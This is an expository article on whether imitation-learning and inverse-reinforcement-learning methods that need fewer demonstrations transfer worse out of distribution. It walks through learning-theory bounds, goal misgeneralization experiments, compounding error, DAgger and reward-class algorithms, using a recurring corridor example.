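# Sample efficiency and out-of-distribution reliability in learning values from demonstrations

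## What is being compared when we ask whether fewer examples mean worse transfer?

Learning from demonstrations, also known as imitation learning, is a family of methods for training a machine by showing it what to do. A person drives a car, guides a robot's arm or answers a question, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour. This is most useful where nobody can write the goal down precisely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that expressing a preference as a mathematical function is hard, and that a machine optimising the wrong function can exploit it in ways its designer never intended. AI safety researchers also hope that a machine could use these methods to learn what people value by watching what they do.

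Each demonstration takes up the time of someone who can do the task, so a method that needs only a few is appealing. But a machine that learned from twenty examples and does well on similar ones may still fail when it faces a setting or a choice unlike any of them. Whether methods that need fewer examples fail this way more often is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and what counts as a new situation.

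### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose a robot watches recordings of people in an office corridor. Each person walks to a red door and goes through it, and the red door is always at the right-hand end. The robot must then run the same errand.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and the position and colour of every door. An action is something the robot can do, such as roll one metre left or right. The dynamics are the rule by which actions change the state: rolling right moves the robot right, unless a wall is in the way. A reward function gives states or actions a numerical score that stands for the goal, for example 1 for reaching the red door and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of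 each action. A demonstration is one recorded walk, a sequence of states and the actions that a person took in them. The value of a policy π is the total reward that it collects on average,

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s and a are the successive states and actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Behaviour cloning learns the policy directly. The engineer picks a type of model, often a neural network, and adjusts it until the actions it predicts in the recorded states match the actions that the people took. The method uses no reward and requires no knowledge of the dynamics. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model further to reproduce example responses, is behaviour cloning with text.

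Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. A common version scores each state and action by a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a), where a feature φ might be the distance to the nearest red object. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, finds the policy that would get the most reward under them, compares that policy with the demonstrations and adjusts the weights. It repeats this until the policy matches the demonstrations. The robot then plans with the learned reward, or trains on it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the reward as feedback.

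Gammelli and colleagues contrast behaviour cloning and IRL using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can look for anywhere.

### A reward as a stand-in for values

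Much of the alignment literature treats a person's values as a reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does so explicitly, defining value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot starts without knowing what that reward is. This treatment is convenient because a reward function ranks outcomes that nobody has demonstrated and lets researchers measure how much a person loses when the machine is wrong about the reward.

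IRL has limits, several of which Arora and Doshi (2018) set out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, so the individual numbers mean little. IRL also needs an assumption about how people act on what they want, usually that they act optimally. Under that assumption, someone who takes a longer route out of habit appears to value the detour. A reward built from features can express only what the designer thought to include. If no feature records that somebody is asleep behind the red door, no choice of weights will make the robot open it quietly. Even a perfectly recovered reward describes only what somebody wanted in one task, not their values as a whole.

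### Two opposite expectations

Arora and Doshi credit Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) with the argument that rewards transfer well because they still describe the goal when the environment changes, whereas even a slight change, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell went further in 2000 and called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. On this view, finding the compact reward that generates the behaviour could let a method both learn from few demonstrations and transfer well.

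Current work makes more qualified claims. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations under a single set of dynamics determine it only in part. A reward is called identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would single it out, rather than leave several rewards that fit equally well.

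One reason to expect worse transfer from fewer examples is that a few demonstrations can settle only so much, and a method that does well on them presumably fills the gaps with assumptions. Some of these assumptions are in the hypothesis class, the set of policies or rewards the learner can consider, and others are in the prior, the weight it gives each of them before it sees any data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it as an advantage of IRL that it can build in such structure, for instance that the reward is linear in known features or depends on only a few of them. If the assumptions are true, they reduce the number of examples needed without making the learner less reliable. If they are false, which is called misspecification, they may do no visible harm where the demonstrations came from and a lot of harm elsewhere. Arora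 and Doshi describe a related risk that users will collect fewer examples because a learner extrapolates well, which may increase the error in the inferred reward.

The corridor example shows that demonstrations may do little to narrow down the goal. "Go to the red door" and "go right" fit every recording equally well, and ten thousand more recordings from the same corridor would not distinguish them. Switching methods would not either, because a cloned policy can respond to the door or to the direction, and an inferred reward can attach to either one.

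Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. These agents had learned from a correct reward and saw no demonstrations, so the failure came from the training levels, where reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the right-hand end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this condition as goal-environment ambiguity. Which examples a learner sees can matter more than how many it sees. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and in a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents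 trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

### Four ways for a situation to be new

A test situation is in-distribution if it is the same kind of situation as the training examples and out-of-distribution if it is a different kind. Situations can differ in several ways, and a method can handle one and fail at another. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates the environment, which includes a transition function (the dynamics), from the task, which consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction and a test of success. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

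A new starting state looks like the mildest change. The robot might start in an alcove that no one entered in the recordings. The goal is the same under both readings of the demonstrations, but a cloned policy has no recorded action to copy. This can also happen when the experimenter changes nothing, because small errors add up and carry the robot into states the expert never visited, a problem known as covariate shift. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026), a policy further trained with reinforcement learning put cream cheese and butter into a basket in 96% of ordinary trials, but in none after two objects in the scene had swapped starting positions.

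Russell's argument applies most directly when the dynamics change. Suppose a barrier now blocks the corridor, and the robot has to go left and through a parallel passage to reach the door. A policy that copied "roll right" pushes against the barrier. A robot that plans with an inferred reward can go round it, whichever of the two rewards it inferred, because the red door is still at the right-hand end. However, the robot must know or learn the new dynamics, which behaviour cloning does not require.

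Moving the red door to the left-hand end is a change of objects or features, and it makes the two rewards send the robot in opposite directions. A robot that plans well will still go to the wrong end if it has learned the wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar choice with an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with either colour or shape being the goal.

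The last kind of shift is a new decision. For example, the robot reaches the door just as somebody arrives with an armful of boxes, and it has to choose between going first, waiting and holding the door. Neither reward covers this choice. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes changes within a task, such as an object's shape, its pose or the lighting, from new tasks that require a robot to recombine what it has learned. New decisions matter most for teaching machines values, because people rely on their values when they have no precedent to copy.

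### Comparing methods at equal in-distribution performance

A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer demonstrations to reach a given level of performance on the training distribution.

Reliability out of distribution has no single measure. The dissertation *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) uses the expected success rate over starting states that the demonstrations did not cover. For inferred rewards, Villin and colleagues use the worst case over a set of dynamics. For each one, they compute the gap between the best value any policy could achieve under the expert's true reward and the value the robot achieves by planning with its inferred reward, and they keep the largest gap. An average and a worst case can rank two methods differently, and the gap can be computed only where the experimenter knows the true reward, which in practice means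 in simulation. A success rate also does not distinguish a robot that gets stuck from one that skilfully goes to the wrong door. Langosco and colleagues call these a failure of capability and a failure of goal, and they think the second may be more dangerous, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can do far more damage.

Whatever the measure, there is a trap in comparing two methods on it directly, because a method that is better at the task in general will usually do better in new situations too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two imaginary classifiers. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second classifier wins on the shifted test by a point, yet it lost fourteen points on the way there and the first lost only five. Their remedy,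 effective robustness, is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in and acc_out are the accuracies of model f in and out of distribution, and β is the out-of-distribution accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. They estimated β from 78 standard image classifiers, which lay almost exactly on a line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports a further regularity from earlier work on images: training on a random subset of the data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness where it was. There, at least, the bare number of examples is not what makes a model fragile.

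Studies of learning from demonstrations rarely include 78 comparable policies to fit a line to. It is simpler to compare two methods at the point where they perform equally well in distribution. The success rates below are invented.

| Demonstrations | Method A, in distribution | Method A, out of distribution | Method B, in distribution | Method B, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 70% | 46% |
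| 20 | 60% | 48% | 80% | 54% |
| 40 | 70% | 56% | 90% | 62% |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| 160 | 90% | 72% | 95% | 67% |

Method B is ahead both in and out of distribution in every row but the last. When both methods succeed 80% of the time in distribution, however, Method A does better out of distribution. It needs 80 demonstrations to reach that level and then succeeds in 64% of the new situations, while Method B needs 20 and succeeds in 54%. The same ten-point gap appears at 70% and at 90%. Method B is four times as sample-efficient but less reliable for its level of skill, as we would expect if there were a trade-off. Real results seldom line up so neatly, so *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) trained each model on subsets of several sizes and interpolated between the results. It found no consistent relation between sample efficiency and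 this kind of reliability in language models.

Matching has a drawback when examples are scarce. Someone who has 20 demonstrations and cannot get more should choose Method B, which succeeds in 54% of new situations against 48% for Method A. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a technique causes. A technique can score positively on one measure and negatively on the other. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but for one common architecture this kind of training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that with few training examples, techniques often failed to improve both measures at once.

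## Where does the missing information come from when a method needs fewer examples?

Each demonstration rules out some of the rules a learner might otherwise follow. A method that needs fewer demonstrations makes up the difference with the assumptions in its hypothesis class and prior. Learning theory makes this tradeoff precise for the training distribution but offers much less beyond it.

### Restricting and weighting hypotheses

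Suppose the hypothesis class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, and one of them is always right. The learner sees m independent examples from one distribution and picks any rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks satisfies

error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The error is the probability that the rule gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from the same distribution. The symbol δ is the chance that the sample is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. A rule with error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

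With a million possible rules, about 340 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error below 5%. With a thousand rules, about 200 are enough. The rules are policies in behaviour cloning and rewards in IRL, so the two methods can start with very different numbers of rules.

A learner can also keep every rule and weight them instead. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a bound for this case:

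R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here R(h) is the expected error of rule h on new examples, R̂(h) is its average error on the n training examples, Δ is the range that the error can span, and P(h) is the rule's prior weight. The square root makes this bound shrink more slowly than the first one, but this bound allows rules that make some mistakes in training. If all the rules have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) is ln |H|. But a rule with a weight of one in a thousand takes the same number of examples to learn whether it is one of infinitely many rules or one of a thousand equally weighted ones.

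Wilson prefers favouring some solutions over others to ruling solutions out, and illustrates why by fitting curves to data. A polynomial with powers up to 15, and a penalty that grew with the power, performed at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial at every training set size. The penalty kept the curve simple when there were few data points, but still let it become complicated when the data supported it.

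Both bounds hold only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. The proof relies on random examples eventually exposing a bad rule. A rule that goes wrong only in situations outside the training distribution will fit every example, however many there are.

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the people in the corridor really were heading for the red door, but the learner's prior gives that goal only 10% and "go right" the other 90%. Bayes' rule tells us how to update these figures:

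new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the demonstration is if the goal is the red door than if it is the right-hand end. In the ordinary corridor both goals predict the same walk, so the ratio is 1. The probability of "red door" stays at 10% after one demonstration and after ten thousand, and all the while the robot does its errand perfectly.

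Somebody moves the door to the left-hand end, and a person walks left. If we assume that people head towards their goal 95% of the time and the other way 5% of the time, this walk is 19 times more likely under the "red door" hypothesis. The odds of that hypothesis rise from 1:9 to about 2:1, a probability of about 68%. A second such walk raises the probability to about 98%.

If the prior had been 1%, the learner would have needed three such walks to get that far. With a prior of zero, it would never have got there, which is the danger of restricting the class too tightly. If the two priors had been swapped, the robot would have gone to the correct end without seeing any unusual demonstrations, and its record in the original corridor would have been the same. Two learners can therefore be equally sample-efficient and still go to opposite ends when the door moves.

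Real hypotheses seldom agree so exactly. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two processes that differ on the training range by a small typical amount g, observed with random noise of size σ. They prove that no test using n examples from that range can guarantee picking the true process with a probability above

Φ(√n · g / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When g is zero, as in the corridor, this is one half, so no test can guarantee better than a coin toss. When g is a hundredth of the noise, the limit is 69% with 10,000 examples and 94% with 100,000. More of the same data can settle the matter eventually, but it may take a great many.

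Examples from just outside the training range are far more useful than examples from inside it. In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four ways of representing the input to a model of a sine wave. Cross-validation, which tests on held-out parts of the training data, identified the right one in 81% of trials. Testing on a narrow strip beyond the training range identified it in every trial.

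### Equally accurate models that part ways

Training a machine learning model usually involves arbitrary choices, such as its random starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that are about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions.

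D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. In the standard model they use, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

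They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The training set, ImageNet, has over a million images, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the variation between copies. The size of that variation depended on how the images were altered. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

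D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between accuracy and reliability. The conflict arises, for example, in a set of skin photographs where doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink, which will be missing when the classifier makes the diagnosis before a doctor has marked the lesion. More photographs of the same kind would only strengthen the association. When a procedure is merely underspecified, a reliable model may already be among the equally accurate ones, and choosing it does not reduce in-distribution accuracy.

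### Which errors more examples can reduce

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a rule h in a target setting T after training in a source setting S:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the rule's error in the source. The second, ½d(S, T), is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the class, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

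For the derivation, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½d(S, T). Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

In the corridor, "red door" and "go right" always agree until the door moves, after which they always disagree. The distance term is therefore 1, its maximum, while λ is 0 because "red door" is right in both settings. The bound then allows any error, which is correct because one of the rules that fit the recordings is always right in the new setting and the other is always wrong.

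The only effect of more source demonstrations is to help the learner find a rule with a low ε_S(h). In a related bound from Tian (2024), only one of the four terms contains the number of source examples, and it falls with the square root of that number. More examples don't affect the terms for a change in the inputs and a change in the right answers. Unlabelled recordings improve the estimate of the distance but don't reduce the distance itself.

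Labelled examples from the target do help. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d(S, T) + λ), which shrinks as α rises. When α is 1, the difference is zero, but the learner then uses only its target examples, and there may be just two or three.

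This bound also suggests that needing fewer examples does not in itself weaken the guarantee for the new setting. When a designer shrinks the hypothesis class to save examples, the distance can only fall or stay the same, because there are fewer pairs of rules to compare, while λ can only rise or stay the same, because there are fewer rules to choose from. If the smaller class still contains a rule that works in both settings, the designer needs fewer examples and gets an equal or better guarantee. Removing that rule makes λ larger.

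But a poor bound is weak evidence that a method will fail. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then tested on photographs where that pixel is yellow. The bound's distance term can be at its maximum, even though nobody seriously expects the network to confuse cats and dogs.

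### An assumption that improves both

Aaronson and colleagues explain the pixel case by assuming that the true rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on at most k of the n available features. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε is

(d + k ln n) / ε,

where d measures how complicated the rules can be once we know which features they use. The term k ln n is the cost of finding those features. For rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, the numerator is about 17 if only two features out of a thousand matter. Without the assumption it is about 1,000.

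The same assumption also helps with transfer. With high probability, every sparse rule that fits the examples has an error of at most ε in any test setting where the features used by that rule and the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change arbitrarily. So a learner that ignores the corner pixel needs fewer photographs, and its error bound still holds when the pixel changes colour.

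Aguilar and colleagues found a similar double benefit in real data. They trained small networks on yeast DNA to recognise stretches that code for proteins. Some versions had facts about the genetic code built in, such as that it is read in groups of three letters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised the score on yeast from 0.745 to 0.962 with the same training data. On the tuberculosis bacterium, the hardest of five organisms left out of training, it raised the score from 0.459 to 0.750.

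Sparsity doesn't help in the corridor example. "Go right" uses no features, while "go to the red door" uses one, the door's position. A learner that prefers the sparsest rule will therefore choose "go right", which is the wrong goal. The transfer guarantee doesn't apply either, because the true rule uses the feature that changes.

### An assumption that saves examples and harms transfer

A preference for simple rules can work against transfer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits the whole training domain and is shorter than the true rule. Being short gives the shortcut a good performance guarantee in distribution, but doesn't help it out of distribution.

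Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a learner should fall for one. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner picks the rule p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's inaccuracy costs. They measure L(p) by how quickly a network learns the rule, so a simple rule here is by definition one that takes few examples. The learner gives up the shortcut for the true rule when N exceeds

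(L_true − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_true).

Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 bits and the shortcut takes 100, but the true rule needs 0.1 extra bits per example and the shortcut needs 0.4. The switch from the shortcut to the true rule then comes at (1,000 − 100) / (0.4 − 0.1) = 3,000 examples. In the corridor, the two rules are equally accurate, so the denominator is zero and the switch never happens.

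Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into small and large. In one version, the digit's colour predicted the answer imperfectly. Networks with few examples relied on colour and those with more relied on shape, which fits the idea that needing fewer examples means transferring less well. In another version, each picture also carried a watermark that predicted the answer very well but took many examples to memorise. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples and switched to the watermark when they had more, so extra examples made them less reliable. Across all the set-ups, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The images were artificial, and each candidate rule used a single kind of feature. In real tasks the features are harder to separate, and a network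 may blend several.

A false assumption can improve performance in distribution. Aguilar and colleagues gave one network periodic features with a frequency 10% too low. Its in-distribution error was 0.004, slightly better than the 0.008 of a network with the right frequency. Out of distribution, its error was 0.258, while the network with the right frequency had an error of 0.008. A network with no periodic features did even worse, at 0.554. But in another test, in which four inputs interacted, a network given the correct features for only some of the inputs did worse than one given none.

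### Why no-free-lunch theorems do not settle the matter

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s can seem to prove that every gain in learning has a matching loss. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. After tasting six kinds, a learner has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, every method scores 50% on average, including one that predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

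No method can learn from data alone. Each needs some assumption about how the examples it has seen relate to those it hasn't. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that a sample-efficient method must transfer worse. It shows that a method that needs few examples has the same average performance as one that needs many, when all logically possible worlds are counted equally. It doesn't establish how performance in one setting relates to performance in another within the same world.

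Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to counting the worlds equally, which they say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. In Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), performance depends on how well a learner's assumptions match the problems it actually meets.

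These objections do not remove the difficulty in the corridor. Aguilar and colleagues point out that their result needs only two smooth, plausible candidates, so ruling out strange worlds does not help. Only data from outside the training range will remove the difficulty.

This theory implies a general trade-off only with the added premise that the quickest rules to learn tend to fail in new settings. The coloured digits fit this premise, but the yeast networks contradict it. There is some reason to worry that it holds when examples are scarce, because designers then choose their assumptions largely by how well they perform on the training distribution, and the network with the wrong frequency would have scored best by that measure.

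## How many demonstrations do copying and reward inference need?

The bounds in the previous section apply to errors on separate examples. A robot in a corridor makes a sequence of decisions, and covariate shift, the drift into unfamiliar states, can turn a small error rate into a large loss.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy takes the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the errand lasts T steps. In the worst case, the robot's first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

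εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) ≤ εT².

The inequality holds because there are T terms and none is larger than εT. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give this derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The quadratic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Researchers call the effect compounding error.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the sum is about 4.9 spoiled steps for a 100-step errand and 18.8 for a 200-step errand. A robot that recovered straight after each mistake would spoil only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of examples, as in the simplest bound of the previous section, an errand twice as long needs about four times as many examples to keep the average number of spoiled steps the same.

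*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The model is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own predictions instead, a mistake carries forward until another mistake cancels it, and the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

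### Asking the expert along the way

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A person first demonstrates the errand, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then controls the robot while the algorithm records the states the robot gets into. The person says what they would have done in each state, and the algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The data therefore include situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

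For a policy with error rate ε in the states that it visits itself, Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost compared with the expert is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In an empty corridor, a step in the wrong direction costs about two steps, one out and one back. With u = 2, an error rate of one in a thousand costs at most 0.2 steps over a 100-step errand. If the wrong step sends the robot down a flight of stairs, even the expert cannot rescue the errand. Then u may be close to T, and the bound is quadratic again.

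DAgger does not necessarily save the expert's time. The number of training rounds in its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert has to label new states in every round. Its error rate may also be higher than that of plain behaviour cloning, because one policy has to fit the expert's labels across a wider range of states.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that querying the expert cannot remove the quadratic cost in general. For |S| states and N demonstrations, they prove that every learner has some problem on which it loses at least on the order of

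|S|T² / N.

This limit holds even if the learner can query the expert during N runs, because in a state that no run has reached, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. Behaviour cloning matches the limit when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Ross and Bagnell's earlier example with a quadratic loss applied only to a learner with a particular pattern of errors, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would solve it perfectly after a single demonstration.

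Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert in every state that appears in the recordings. In other states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that make the robot visit states about as often as the expert did. Its loss is at most on the order of |S|T^(3/2)/N, and no algorithm that knows the dynamics can guarantee a loss below the order of |S|T/N. With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the upper bound is 50 points out of a possible 100 for behaviour cloning and 5 for the new algorithm, while the theoretical limit is 0.5.

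This complicates comparisons with IRL, which usually has access to the dynamics when behaviour cloning does not. If IRL needs fewer demonstrations, some of the reduction may come from knowing the dynamics rather than from learning a reward.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning does not always pay a penalty for long tasks. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove a version of their result in which a complete answer counts as one action. If the demonstrator acts optimally and belongs to a class of |Π| policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ

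loss ≤ 6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / m,

where m is the number of complete demonstrations and the reward for a whole answer lies between 0 and 1. The length of the answer does not appear.

The improvement comes from treating a whole run as one example. The algorithm minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of −ln π(a|s) over all the recorded actions, rather than the number of wrong steps. This selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. The dynamics multiply that probability by the same factor for every policy, so the algorithm does not need a model of them. With a million policies, about 2,100 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 5% with 95% probability, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

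This guarantee depends on how the reward and the class of policies scale with length. If the robot can earn one point at every step, the maximum total is T points rather than 1, and the bound on lost points grows in proportion to T. The guarantee also requires that the number of policies not grow with T, which is reasonable if the robot follows the same rule throughout. If it may need a different rule at every step, ln |Π| also grows in proportion to T, and the two effects together make the bound quadratic in T again. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound allows for both effects, so it does not contradict the newer result.

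For a demonstrator who may not be optimal, Joshi and colleagues give a general bound equal to the square root of the one above. The same 5% guarantee then takes about 42,000 demonstrations instead of 2,100. People are rarely optimal, so the larger number may be more relevant to learning human values.

### Counting rewards instead of policies

A maths question can have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation, but a learner needs to produce only one. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the reward, rather than the demonstrator's policy, belongs to a small known class. The reward determines which answers are correct, and the demonstrator can choose among them in any way.

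If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class. We can turn any policy class into a reward class that is no larger by giving each policy a reward function that assigns 1 to every answer the policy might give and 0 to every other answer. A learner that does well under the reward function built from the demonstrator's policy also does well under the true reward, because an optimal demonstrator gives only correct answers.

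A class of rewards can correspond to a far larger class of optimal policies. Suppose there are 100 questions with two correct answers each. For each question, an optimal policy can always give the first correct answer, always give the second, or choose evenly between them. Even counting only these options, a single reward has 3^100 optimal policies, or about 5 × 10^47. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner given this reward needs no demonstrations to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations will let it reproduce the demonstrator's preferences among the answers.

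Behaviour cloning usually relies on maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail however many demonstrations there are. In their simplest example, each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the true reward only 0 is correct, while under an alternative reward both are. Every demonstration therefore shows a 0, which fits both rewards. Maximum likelihood makes the learner copy the 0s on questions it has seen, but on a new question the learner can give any answer that either reward accepts. It may therefore answer 1, even though 0 is correct under both rewards, and if the supply of questions is large enough, it can be wrong on almost all of them.

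The learner fails in this example only if it chooses unluckily between policies that fit the recordings equally well. A real network that had seen only 0s would probably answer 0 to new questions too. But Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail when there is a unique best fit. For example, a question might have 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true reward, 10 are correct under a rival reward, and only one is correct under both. The demonstrator always gives that one. If the learner assumes that demonstrators choose evenly among correct answers, each recording has a probability of 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the rival. The learner therefore picks the rival, chooses evenly among its ten answers and is right a tenth of the time. More demonstrations only strengthen its preference for the wrong reward, because its model is misspecified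 and the demonstrator doesn't actually choose evenly.

Joshi and colleagues' own algorithm keeps a weight for every reward in the class, starting with equal weights. For each question, it does the following:

1. It gives the answer for which the rewards that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. It looks at the demonstrator's answer and drops every reward that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the algorithm's own answer.

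The algorithm makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of rewards, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers were correct. The total weight never rises, because the rewards whose weight doubles in step 3 weigh no more in total than those removed in step 2. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. With a million rewards, the limit is 19 mistakes, and with a trillion it is 39. Without the doubling step, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R| itself.

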